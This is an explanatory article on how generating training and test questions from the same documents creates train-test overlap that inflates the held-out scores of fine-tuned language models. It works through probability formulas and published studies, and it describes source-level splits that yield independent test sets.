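# Training and test questions generated from one corpus: how their overlap inflates the scores of fine-tuned language models, and how to build independent test sets

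## What does a held-out score measure, and how are questions generated from documents?

A held-out score is a language model's score on questions its developers kept out of its training set. Developers use it to predict how the model will do on new questions. Many now use a second language model, the generator, to write question-answer pairs from a company's manuals, reports or articles. They train on most of the pairs and test on the rest. The generator usually writes several pairs from one passage, so a test question is often closely related to a question in the training set. This can raise the model's score above what it would get on equally hard questions that aren't closely related to any training question. The difference between the two scores is the inflation.

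### Fine-tuning and the held-out principle

A language model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which its developer trains it to predict text from a very large collection, much of it taken from the web. Fine-tuning is shorter, further training on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose. For question answering, each example, or item, is a question with its reference answer. The training program feeds in the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise that probability. It often makes more than one pass through the full set of items. Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *ECG-LLM*, fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models on literature about electrocardiography and stopped after two passes because the error on a separate validation set had begun to rise.

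Many teams leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LM-DSB* (Zhao, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that drafts safety bulletins for construction sites, reports that this reduces the number of trainable parameters by about 99.8%. The reduction makes fine-tuning possible on an ordinary workstation, which is one reason so many organisations now fine-tune models on their own documents.

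After fine-tuning, a good score on the training items proves little because the model has already seen the answers. Developers therefore divide their data and score the model on the part it was not trained on. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Course slides from the University of British Columbia state the rule that test data must not influence training in any way, and compare breaking it to seeing information about an exam before its release.

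Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what has to be true for the practice to work. Write f for the model, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the n test questions and their answers, and ℓ for a function that gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test yields the empirical error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer, however, wants the expected error, the average over all the cases that could turn up:

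R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With this choice of ℓ, the held-out score is 1 − R̂(f). It is a fair estimate of 1 − R(f) if the test data are independent of the model, the test cases are drawn independently from one fixed population, and there are enough of them that the average would change little with another sample.

A test set is no longer independent of a fine-tuned model if the developer trained the model on the test questions or on rewordings of them. Training on a rewording makes the model's weights depend on the content of the test question, even though the question itself never appeared in training.

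The right population of questions depends on the target claim, the statement about the model that the score is meant to support. Claiming that a model can answer questions about new manuals requires test items from manuals that played no part in training, while claiming that it has absorbed the training manuals does not. The population also depends on how people phrase their questions, as the electrocardiography study shows. On multiple-choice questions that a generator had written from the same literature as the training data, the larger fine-tuned model scored 92.0%, against 88.2% for the same model before fine-tuning. On 40 questions from a cardiologist, which were more complex, both fine-tuned models did slightly worse than their originals. Ahrens and colleagues attribute this to training data with too little variety. The cardiologist's questions also differed in format and difficulty,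 so the reversal doesn't measure inflation, but it does show that a score on generated questions may reveal little about how well a model will answer users' questions.

### From documents to a score

The usual pipeline has eight steps: collect documents, cut them into chunks, prompt a generator for several items per chunk, filter the items, shuffle them, split them (often 80% for training and 20% for testing), fine-tune, and score. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) used much the same pipeline at the car maker BMW in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to convert PDF car manuals to text, including descriptions of the pictures and icons. They then used the manuals' 2,168 sections as chunks, which averaged 107 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).

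GPT-4o also generated the questions. It was instructed to cover each section exhaustively and produced 15,353 items, or about seven per section. The reference answers averaged 15 tokens, so the answers for a typical section are together roughly as long as the section itself, which leaves little room for seven unrelated facts. The team put 13,936 items into the training set and 1,417 into the test set, fine-tuned four models, and used GPT-4o to judge whether their answers were correct.

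Sturm and colleagues do not state whether items from the same section, or the same manual, could fall on both sides of that split. Their reasoning suggests that they expected this. They wanted the training items to cover nearly everything in the manuals, and they excluded questions on subjects found in neither the training data nor the documents available for search. This design is sensible for comparing ways of giving a model access to a fixed body of documents, but the scores do not measure how well the models would handle a new BMW manual.

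Other pipelines differ mostly in chunk size and the number of items requested. *ECG-LLM* used book chapters, up to ten at a time. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) describes chunks of only 64 words with four items each. The generator sometimes also received the neighbouring chunks as background, but was told to take questions and answers only from the target passage. The prompt in *PDF Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) is typical: "generate 5 questions that cover all information from the context". Some teams generate questions and answers in separate steps. *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025) reports generating up to ten questions for each of 11,960 IBM technical notes, then using a second prompt for the answers, which yielded 55,179 items in the end.

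The generated questions are then filtered, sometimes heavily. For a second dataset, built from records of vehicle defects, the BMW team had the generator grade its own items from zero to four and kept only the fours. The IBM pipeline removed questions without an answer in the document and answers unrelated to their question. *pdfQA* (Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues, 2026), which built a test set and trained no model on it, kept 1,982 of 7,655 generated items after checks for quality and difficulty. All of these filters check each item separately, so they can remove wrong answers and vague questions but will keep two sound questions about the same fact.

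Some items draw on several passages. Schimanski and colleagues gave their generator between 5 and 15 paragraphs for each question, chosen because they were close together in the document or similar in meaning. Zhao and colleagues combined text segments in threes and had GPT-4 write six items for each combination, so that answering would require material from more than one segment. They obtained 10,837 items from 37 safety documents, which implies about 1,800 combinations. If no segment had been reused, the corpus of about 324,000 words would have been divided into about 5,400 segments averaging 60 words. The segments were far longer than that, up to 4,000 characters, so the same segment almost certainly went into several combinations. An item can therefore share text with many others through any of its three segments. The team kept the identifiers of the source segments with each item, so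 these links can be traced, and it evaluated the finished system against bulletins written by experts rather than held-out items.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, built longer chains from commercial contracts. They extracted single-fact items from each clause, linked related facts into a path, and then had a generator write one question that needed the whole path. Unlike in the usual procedure, they divided the 510 contracts into training, development and test groups before cutting any of them up. This is a source-level split, which puts all items from one document in the same group. *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026) used a related design that keeps clusters of similar material together. *ECG-LLM* instead split the items within each file 80/10/10, so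 every file supplied both training and test items.

### An invented example: 200 maintenance manuals

Suppose a company has 200 maintenance manuals, each for a different machine. A generator writes ten items from each, 2,000 in all. The team shuffles the items and takes 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. This is an item-level split because it assigns individual items at random, regardless of which manual they came from.

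One manual contains the sentence "Tighten the coolant pump mounting bolts to 24 newton metres." The generator, instructed to produce several questions, writes two items from this sentence. The first question is "What torque do the mounting bolts of the coolant pump require?" and the second is "How tight should a technician make the bolts that hold the coolant pump in place?" The answer to both is 24 newton metres. These are sibling items, meaning items generated from the same source document, and here they also cover the same fact. The shuffle puts the first item in the training set and the second in the test set.

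This is a common outcome. Any given pair of items has about a 32% chance of being split between the training and test sets, and if one of the two is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. Each test item has nine siblings from the same manual, of which about seven on average will be training items. Most of these will concern other facts, but they still cover the same machine and share the test item's vocabulary and habits of phrasing. All such shared content, from identical wording to the same fact asked differently, counts as overlap.

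The team drew its 400 test items at random, as textbooks recommend, but only from the 2,000 items about these 200 manuals. If its claim is about a machine that these manuals don't cover, that pool is the wrong population, and a larger random sample from it would not help.

Contamination is a related problem in which a language model is scored on questions it read during pretraining. It happens because public benchmarks, often including their answers, are on the web, where developers collect pretraining text. The IBM study avoided question sets based on Wikipedia for this reason. The person running the test usually did not assemble the pretraining text and often cannot inspect it. With the manuals, the developer creates the overlap while making the data, so it would arise even if the documents were secret and the questions were new. The developer also has both the training and test questions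 and can check them for overlap. The two problems may occur together. Sturm and colleagues assumed that parts of their car manuals, which customers can obtain, were already in pretraining data.

### Closed-book and open-book testing

A developer can ask the model the torque question in two ways. In closed-book testing, the prompt contains only the question, so the figure of 24 newton metres has to come from the model's weights. In open-book testing, the prompt also includes the passage, and the model only has to find and report the figure. Retrieval-augmented generation, which Sturm and colleagues compared with fine-tuning, is an open-book method in which a search program picks the passages and may pick the wrong ones.

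The IBM study tested models on questions written by people, both with and without the right document in the prompt. Models trained on the small human-written set did best when the document was included, while models trained on the generated items did best when it wasn't. Without the document, all the models' answers were much further from the reference wording.

Overlap affects scores differently in the two settings because fine-tuning adds different things in each. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles. A generator wrote 12 items per article, eight for training and four held out, so each adapter was tested on items from the same article as its training items. They scored the answers by token F1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. With the article in the prompt, the base model scored 0.504 and the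 article's own adapter scored 0.822. Adapters trained on other articles recovered 82% of that gain in a pooled comparison over collections of 16 or more articles. Most of what fine-tuning added was therefore a general tendency to extract short answers from the supplied text, which a model can learn from any document.

Without the article, the result reversed. Pulici and colleagues rewrote the held-out facts as sentences with a blank to fill, a format that none of the adapters had been trained on. The foreign adapters recovered 2% of the own adapter's gain, with a confidence interval from −19% to 17%, so they may have recovered nothing. Facts about an article came from training on that article. The team used blanks because scores on ordinary closed-book questions seem to partly reward answers of the expected form. On those questions, adapters trained on an article's questions without its text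 scored 0.426, above the 0.399 of adapters trained on the text, even though they filled in fewer blanks correctly than the unmodified base model.

Some closed-book projects deliberately test a model on the same facts it was trained on. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) wanted an adapter to absorb a set of documents so that nobody would need to search them. For each claim in the documents, a generator wrote eight differently worded questions for training and two more for testing. The best adapter for a set of 15 documents answered 84.2% of the held-out questions about known facts, while the base model without any document scored about zero. This result is sound evidence that the adapter can recall those facts under a new wording, which a test without overlap could not have shown. The closed-book score on a document absent from training would depend almost entirely on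 what the model had learned in pretraining.

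## How does the same text reach both the training set and the test set?

The two questions about the coolant pump bolts ended up on opposite sides of the split because the generator had written several items from one passage. Overlap can also arise when consecutive chunks share text, the generator produces repeated questions about the same few facts, or the documents repeat one another. Developers also make copies on purpose when they reword items to enlarge a dataset or have several models write from the same brief. Some of this overlap can remain even if the developer splits the data by document.

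### Several items from one passage

Generators can write many items from one passage. *Reference-Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering over Heterogeneous Proprietary Documents* (2025) describes a dataset of 59,402 items generated from 4,662 chunks of vehicle test reports, or about 13 items per chunk. The team kept all the items from one chunk on the same side of the split, but different chunks of the same report could still be on opposite sides.

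With an item-level split, siblings almost always land on both sides. Let p be the share of items that go to training and m the number of items per document. A test item has m − 1 siblings, and each of them misses the training set with probability 1 − p. The chance that at least one sibling is in training is therefore:

P(sibling in training) = 1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.80 with two items per document, 0.96 with three and 0.998 with five. A different ratio barely helps. If only half the items go to training and each document has ten, the chance is still 0.998. (The formula treats the items as if a separate coin toss assigned each one, which is close enough for a dataset of any size.)

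Text from one source item can reach both the training set and the test set when researchers build several rows from each item and split the rows at random. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which trains small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct, acknowledges that this mistake inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

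Training and test questions can overlap even when they don't come from splitting a single set of questions. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* took its evaluation questions from existing annotations and used a generator only for the training questions. Both sets were still about the same documents, and the paper reports the overlap between them but does not remove it.

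Developers often let consecutive chunks overlap so that a cut doesn't separate a sentence from its context. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes chunks of 1,000 characters, made for a search program, each of which shares its last 200 characters with the next. A question generator given the same chunks would receive about a quarter of the text twice. If the sentence about the coolant pump fell in an overlap, the generator would receive it in two separate calls. The second call would include no record of the first, so the generator could write almost the same question both times. Splitting the questions by chunk could then put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

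Some pipelines take chunks from random positions instead, which produces far more overlap. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) sampled 4,096 chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens from a 20,001-token research paper, so a typical sentence would have appeared in roughly 150 chunks.

### A generator that returns to the same facts

A sibling may concern a different fact from the test item, so the first formula says little about how often the model has already learned the answer. For that, the number of facts in the document matters too. Suppose a document holds F facts and the generator asks about each equally often. Any one sibling is in the training set with probability p and concerns the test item's fact with probability 1/F, which gives:

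P(same fact in training) = 1 − (1 − p/F)^(m − 1)

If ten questions are generated from a manual with twenty facts, each about a fact chosen at random, and 80% of questions are randomly assigned to training, a test question has about a 31% chance of covering the same fact as at least one training question. The chance is higher for short passages, and would be 65% for seven questions on a passage with five facts.

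The chance that a test question covers the same fact as a training question also rises if the generator produces more questions about some facts than others. If half the questions are about four of the twenty facts, the chance is 61% for a test question about one of those four and 20% for a test question about one of the other sixteen, for an average of 41%.

Both results assume that the generator picks a fact independently for each question, which may be too pessimistic. A generator that writes all ten questions in one call has its earlier questions in its context and may avoid repeating them. If no two questions were about the same fact, the chance would be zero.

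The study by Alimaskina and colleagues gives some idea of what generators do in practice. Besides the research paper, the team used ten patients' records and 16 scientific papers, each collection about 100,000 tokens long. Two sizes of Qwen3 wrote questions and requests from five types of prompt, which asked for factual questions, summaries, restructured data, practical uses and creative discussion. The larger model then extracted from the chunk the exact words each question depended on.

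As the team generated more questions, the share of text that supported at least one question rose quickly and then levelled off. It reached 93–94% for the single paper and between 75.5% and 86.4% for the two larger collections. The team generated about 65,000 interactions for each larger collection, more than one for every two tokens of text, yet roughly a seventh to a quarter of the material supported no question. Other passages supported many questions each, even within one type of prompt.

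Changing the prompt did not solve this. Across pairs of prompt types, the Jaccard index (the amount of text that both used divided by the amount that either used) averaged 0.55–0.68 for the single paper and about 0.39–0.46 for the longer collections. Overlap this high can arise by chance, since two prompts that each drew on a random three quarters of the text would score 0.6. The passages still untouched after 65,000 attempts are better evidence that the questions cluster.

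Layout is part of the reason the same text reaches both sets. Headings, lists, dense numbers and leftover markup all attracted questions. When the team added a banner above an unremarkable paragraph to call it the most important passage in the excerpt, the share of questions drawing on that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%.

Generating a large number of questions also produces repeats. In a separate test on a table of 600 cells, 5,000 factual questions covered 504 cells, or roughly ten questions per cell covered. All these figures describe repetition within generated training data. Alimaskina and colleagues did not hold out any items as a test set, but a random split would have spread the repeats across the training and test sets.

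In the same study, the team planted a piece of web markup in the documents to attract questions, then tested two ways to reduce the repetition. In the patient records, 52.6% of questions concerned the markup. Requesting four different questions in one call cut this to 32.1%, and assigning each question a particular sentence cut it to 17.4%. The objection to the formula is therefore right that generators repeat themselves less when they write several questions together, but some repetition remains.

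Two smaller studies also indicate that using a different generator for the test set does not guarantee different questions. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) had ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 write 20 security questions for each of three documents, and both models drew disproportionately on the beginning and end of the documents. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), several models wrote questions without any source documents. A human reader found only 346 distinct tasks among the 420 questions, six of which were versions of the same puzzle about a bat and a ball.

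### Text that the documents or the pipeline repeat

Companies reuse text. A safety warning may appear in every manual, a new edition may change two pages out of a hundred, and one report may quote another. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) measured how common this is. They had a language model break passages into single facts, searched the rest of the collection for similar ones, and had the model judge which were equivalent. In annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 63.2% of facts also appeared in another passage. The figure was 49.7% for patents, 25.1% for the US legal code and 1.4% for Wikipedia.

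The other passage might be in the same document, so a source-level split would deal with some of this repetition. Even so, many experiments on question answering use Wikipedia articles. Given the gap between Wikipedia and the other collections, these experiments will tend to understate the problem for a company with years of similar reports.

A source-level split can fail when the corpus contains revisions of the same document. Suppose it contains three editions of one manual, each with the same twenty facts and ten items, and the developer treats each edition as a separate document. A test item comes from one edition. Each of the other two goes to training with probability 0.8, and its ten items include the tested fact with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The chance that at least one of them puts the fact into training is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.40)², or 54%, compared with 31% for a single manual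 under an item-level split. With an item-level split across all three editions, the chance would be 69%.

The same answer can appear in both the training set and the test set even when the questions differ. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) is about a system that converts database code from Oracle's format to PostgreSQL's and keeps a memory of past conversions. In the original split, 264 of the 367 test units (72%) had the same PostgreSQL target text as a training unit.

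The pipeline may then add more repetition. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, analysed all 2.51 billion tokens that one system had produced from 167,034 patient narratives, including question-answer pairs, relations between medical terms, medication lists and summaries. Unique content made up 10.9% of the tokens, 79.4% was redundant, and the rest consisted of identifiers and similar structure.

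Most of the redundancy was source text that the software had copied into individual items as context, which made up 67.5% of all tokens. Text from a narrative appeared on average 42.8 times in one patient's output, although many of the copies were single sentences. Because open-book items include their source passage, a random split would put the same patient's history in both training and test prompts, regardless of the questions. Assigning all of a patient's items to the same set would prevent this.

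It would not deal with the remaining 11.9%, which was text the model had generated more than once, often for different patients. Such text accounted for 51.3% of tokens in the questions about patients' risks but only 0.0005% in the summaries. The system wrote one summary per patient and copied no source text into it, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on what a developer asks for. Lazem and Teahan were not studying held-out scores, and their percentages are shares of tokens, which don't translate directly into the share of test items with a duplicate in training.

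### Rewordings, templates and shared briefs

Teams that have too few examples often add altered copies. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on Reddit posts about four mental-health conditions. Their collection held 149,195 original posts and 113,081 copies, made by swapping in synonyms and deleting random words. After a random split that put 80% of the records in the training set, 50.2% of the test records had another version of the same post in the training set. Nobody had recorded which post each copy came from, so the team inferred it from similarity.

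A filter for near-identical wording flagged 29.1% of the test records, but 30.0% of the records it did not flag still had a related record in the training set.

The four classes also provide a check on the first formula. Among schizophrenia posts, where an original and its copies formed a group of 70 records on average, every test record had a relative in training. For anxiety, where groups averaged 7.7 records, 99.5% of test records had one. For depression, where groups averaged 3.7, 94.7% did, compared with the 98.7% that the formula gives for a group of exactly that size. Real groups vary in size, and a post with no copies has no relatives. The team had made no copies of the posts about suicidal thoughts, and none of those had a relative.

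Templates also put the same text in both sets, on a larger scale. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes data for a classifier that would judge how urgently a patient writing in Kinyarwanda needs care. A program added different greetings, time expressions and closing lines to each sentence, turning one sentence about a fever and a rash into 446 rows. In the first version of the data, every row of one evaluation set used a phrase that was also in the training set. A file accompanying the data recorded this overlap from the beginning, but the only two fields anyone read both showed zero.

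If a template allows few combinations, the program will also produce identical items by chance. This happened in bAbI, a dataset of 20 artificial reasoning tasks. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022), in *StepGame*, found that 23.2% of the test samples in bAbI's task on relative positions also occurred in training. For bAbI's path-finding task, they compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and found that 80.2% of these pairs in the test set also occurred in training.

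Both bAbI tasks use the same four names and four spatial relations throughout. Shi and colleagues built StepGame to replace them, using 26 names, eight relations and stories of varying length. Before they added distracting details and varied the wording, the overlap between the training and test sets was 1.09%, all of it from one-step stories. Only 10,400 one-step stories are possible, compared with more than 23 million two-step stories.

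Different models also produce similar texts when they write from the same brief. In *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), eight models each wrote a document from each of 600 briefs, which specified such things as subject, genre, audience and length. Splitting the documents individually left 598 briefs with documents on both sides of the split, while keeping each brief's documents together reduced that number to zero. These documents were for testing classification and search, but a developer who asks several models for questions about each chunk creates the same structure, with the chunk in place of the brief. Questions about the same chunk are therefore not independent just because different models wrote them.

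A developer can group documents by brief only if the briefs were recorded. In SHELF's released collection, 42,532 of the 62,899 documents date from before Bommarito stored the briefs, and they are still split by document. *Small Is Enough* (2026) avoids the problem in a related setting, where several models rewrite a person's paragraph and an adapter learns to restore the original. Each paragraph has an identifier, and all its rewritten versions go to the same side of the split.

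Even careful grouping can miss a common origin. GSM-Symbolic is a set of templates for school mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) first divided the templates within each level into a pilot sample and a held-out pool. No template was in both, but the pilot drew on roughly 35 original questions, and 28 to 37, depending on the split, also had a template from another level in the held-out pool. The experiment tried to plan later tests from earlier results and involved no training, but the same grouping would also fail to separate a training set from a test set.

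### How close is the overlap?

The overlap between a training item and a test item can range from identical wording to a shared habit of phrasing. The table lists training questions that overlap with the test question "What torque do the mounting bolts of the coolant pump require?", starting with the closest.

| Kind of overlap | Training question |
|---|---|
| Identical item | What torque do the mounting bolts of the coolant pump require? |
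| Near-duplicate | What torque do the coolant pump mounting bolts require? |
| Paraphrase | How tight should a technician make the bolts that hold the coolant pump in place? |
| Same fact asked differently | Which bolts need a torque of 24 newton metres? |
| Different fact from the same document | How often does the coolant need changing? |
| Same generator and style only | What torque do the blade guard bolts of the band saw require? (from another manual) |

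A near-duplicate differs from the test question by a few words. The paraphrase shares hardly any wording with it but asks for the same thing, and a model that has learned to answer one can answer the other. This makes the two questions semantic duplicates. The reversed question in the fourth row uses the same fact but has a different answer, so it is a semantic duplicate only if a model that has learned the fact in one direction can also answer in the other.

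A developer who looks only for identical items can miss most of the overlap. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026), a study of models that write programs for quantum computers, reports that in a test split of 400 rows, only 8.5% copied a training row character for character, while 74.5% were variants of a training instance.

Questions about different facts can still share a subject. ScientistQA, for example, has several questions about each scientist. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which uses this dataset to train classifiers on model activations, points out that a random split puts the same person in both the training and test sets even though no row is duplicated, and treats this as leakage. For question answering, whether this overlap is a problem depends on what the test score is meant to show.

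The weakest kind of overlap can survive even a split by source, because the generator reuses the same patterns across documents. Linjordet's *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) showed a similar effect with older, template-based methods. Shared templates carried information from training to test questions and affected scores, although the models could still answer test questions after a stricter split.

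Language models may also repeat particular details across the texts they generate. For *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), Anthropic's Claude invented people with life stories, and the researchers put different people in the training and test sets. Only two of the 240 test questions appeared word for word in the training set, but 20 of the 27 hobbies appeared in both sets. One person in each set owned an original 1959 Blue Note pressing of John Coltrane's *Giant Steps*. Atlantic, not Blue Note, released the album, so the same error appeared in both sets.

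## Why does overlap raise the score of a fine-tuned model?

Overlap raises the score by making some test questions easier for the model. How much the score rises depends on how many questions overlap and how much easier they become. It is harder to explain why they become easier, because the model may have memorised an answer, learned the fact from a differently worded training question, or only picked up patterns in the generator's output.

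### The score as a weighted mean

Sort the test items into groups, called strata, by how they overlap with the training set. If stratum k contains a share wₖ of the items, and the model answers a share aₖ of those correctly, the held-out score A is:

A = Σ wₖ aₖ

Now take just two strata. Let o be the share of test items that overlap with training, a_o the model's accuracy on them, and a_n its accuracy on the rest. Then A = o·a_o + (1 − o)·a_n, and subtracting a_n from both sides gives:

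A − a_n = o(a_o − a_n)

This difference is the inflation, provided the two strata are equally hard.

With ten questions on a manual of twenty facts, about 31% of test questions shared a fact with a training question. If the model answers 90% of those correctly and 50% of the others, it scores 62.4%, 12.4 points above its accuracy on questions without overlap. Readers can't detect this inflation from the total score, because a model that answered 62.4% of each kind correctly would get the same total.

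Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, derived a similar formula for collections of source code. The measured score is (1 − d)f̄ + dβ, where d is the share of files that are surplus copies, f̄ is the average score over distinct files, and β is the average score over the surplus copies. As d grows, the surplus copies have more weight in the measured score.

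### Repeated questions in human-written datasets

The founding study of this effect in question answering, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020), used models that are now old and questions written by people. It examined Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which consist of questions people typed into search engines, and TriviaQA, which comes from trivia websites. The creators of all three datasets had split the questions at random into training and test sets, and no question appeared word for word in both.

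The team first searched automatically for shared answers and found that between 58% and 72% of test items, depending on the dataset, had an answer that also occurred in training. Finding repeated questions took human judgement, so the team drew 1,000 items from each test set and showed annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each item. The annotators marked a test question as repeated if a training question paraphrased it and had the same answer. Two people annotated a sample of 100 items and agreed 93% of the time.

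The share of repeated questions was 32.5% for Natural Questions, 33.6% for TriviaQA and 27.5% for WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 pairs of repeated questions, 81 differed by only a word or two. Matching five of the pairs required real understanding, including one that described the island of Lindisfarne in two very different ways.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several models separately on repeated questions, on new questions whose answer occurred in training, and on questions with neither kind of overlap. For Natural Questions, the table gives the percentage of answers that matched a reference answer exactly, ignoring case, punctuation and articles.

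| System | Total | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (open-book) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR (open-book) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup by embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup by TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

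The open-book systems took their passages from Wikipedia. BART scored 26.5 overall but failed almost completely on new material. The three strata make up 32.5%, 31.1% and 36.4% of the questions, so they contribute about 22.0, 3.2 and 0.3 points. The unrounded contributions add up to 25.4 rather than 26.5, probably because the share of repeated questions comes from a sample. Repeated questions account for about 86% of BART's score.

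When the two strata without repeated questions are combined, BART's accuracy on new questions is 5.1%. The difference a_o − a_n is therefore 62.5 points, and the two-stratum formula gives an inflation of about 20 points. The same calculation gives about 10 points for FiD. FiD's accuracy fell less on new questions because it could find answers in Wikipedia.

In the last two rows, a program found the training question most similar to each test question and returned that training question's answer, instead of having a language model answer. The TF-IDF version compared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and scored 22.2 without any training. The other version compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and scored 26.7, slightly higher than BART.

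### Were the repeated questions easier anyway?

Some of the gap in scores between test items with and without overlap has a cause other than the overlap itself. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, should appear less often among the items without overlap. A model is more likely to have learned about these answers in pretraining, and more likely to guess them.

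To separate the two effects, let a_o′ be the accuracy the model would have had on the overlapping items if the developer had left their counterparts out of training. The gap then has two parts:

a_o − a_n = (a_o − a_o′) + (a_o′ − a_n)

Overlap causes the first part and a difference in difficulty causes the second, so the inflation is o(a_o − a_o′). If the repeated questions would have been 10 points easier for BART even without the overlap, the inflation of its score falls from about 20 points to about 17.

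For BART, a difference in difficulty can't plausibly explain most of the gap, because BART would have had to answer two thirds of the repeated questions without having trained on them, while answering only 5% of the others. The explanation is less clear for FiD, which scored 71.3% on repeated questions and about 41% on the rest. Easier questions could account for a fair part of that gap. Measuring a_o′ would have required retraining each system without the repeated questions, but Lewis and colleagues mostly analysed predictions from systems that others had trained.

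The lookups avoid the problem because all their correct answers come from the training set. Their results show that a system could get 22 to 27 points on this test without being able to answer a new question, so a lookup is also a useful check for overlap.

Generated items probably have the same bias. A fact that has several questions because it appeared in a heading or a list may also be easier for the model than a fact with only one question, which may come from the middle of a dense paragraph.

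### Memorised answers, familiar answers and reworded facts

BART's results suggest that training can help in two distinct ways. When a test question repeats a training question, the model only has to recognise it and recall the answer it was trained on. The larger T5 scored highest on these repeated questions, at 77.2%, but scored 9.4% on questions with no overlap.

When a test question is new but its answer appeared in training, the model can choose from answers it has seen. BART scored 10.2% on such questions and 0.8% on those with new answers. Lewis and colleagues concluded that it could not produce an answer that was absent from training. If the maintenance manuals use only four torque values between them, a model that has learned those values can guess correctly about a quarter of the time, even if it has learned nothing about the pump. Whether that is a fault depends on the target claim,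 since a new machine's manual may use the same four values.

A model can also learn a fact from one wording and use it to answer a question worded differently. Such rewordings are hard for a developer to detect, as the paper *soft contamination* notes, but they don't always help the model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed facts through a language model's pretraining and tested each in six formats, including open questions, sentence completion and multiple choice. Once a fact had become retrievable in one format, it was retrievable in multiple choice by the expected time in 72.3% of cases, compared with 49.7% for open questions and 31.9% for sentence completion.

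Those figures come from pretraining and concern changes of format more than changes of wording. They suggest that a reworded training item should raise the score by less than a near-duplicate would, but repetition can make up the difference. Figuerola Hurtado's adapter could answer most newly worded questions after training on several wordings of each claim. A generator that repeatedly writes questions about the same fact supplies such varied wordings, even if no one intends it to.

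### Invented events: did the model learn the facts or the style?

Fine-tuning also teaches a model how long the generator's answers usually are, which phrases it uses most and what kinds of things it asks about. The clearest attempt to separate learning these patterns from learning facts used invented events, which the models could not have read about in pretraining.

For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a fact sheet for each. From each sheet, GPT-4o wrote documents in the style of news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, then wrote questions about each document. GPT-4o also tried to answer the questions without the documents, and the team's accuracy tests used only the questions judged impossible to answer that way. The team then converted the questions to multiple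 choice with four options.

The team divided the documents in three ways. In the event split, they put all documents about two thirds of the events in the training set and withheld the rest. In the document split, they withheld one document in each style per event, so every event still appeared in training. In the style split, they withheld one whole style, such as all the news articles, and training again covered every event. They also made a version of the event split that used only the fact sheets for training.

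The team then trained base models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models never trained on the questions, so any improvement had to transfer from training on documents to answering questions, which is harder than transferring between two questions about the same fact.

Accuracy rose after training on the invented documents, but not after training on web text alone. It rose most with the document and style splits, which covered every event, and less with the event split. The fact sheets helped least, even though the model had memorised most of them. These comparisons suggest that learning the events raised accuracy, and that a model learns facts better from varied documents than from a bare list.

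The event split complicates this. The team scored Llama-3.1-8B separately on questions about events it had trained on and questions about withheld events:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained events (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Withheld events (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events that its training text did not cover. The final scores differ by 1.9 points, which is about one standard error even if we treat every question as independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

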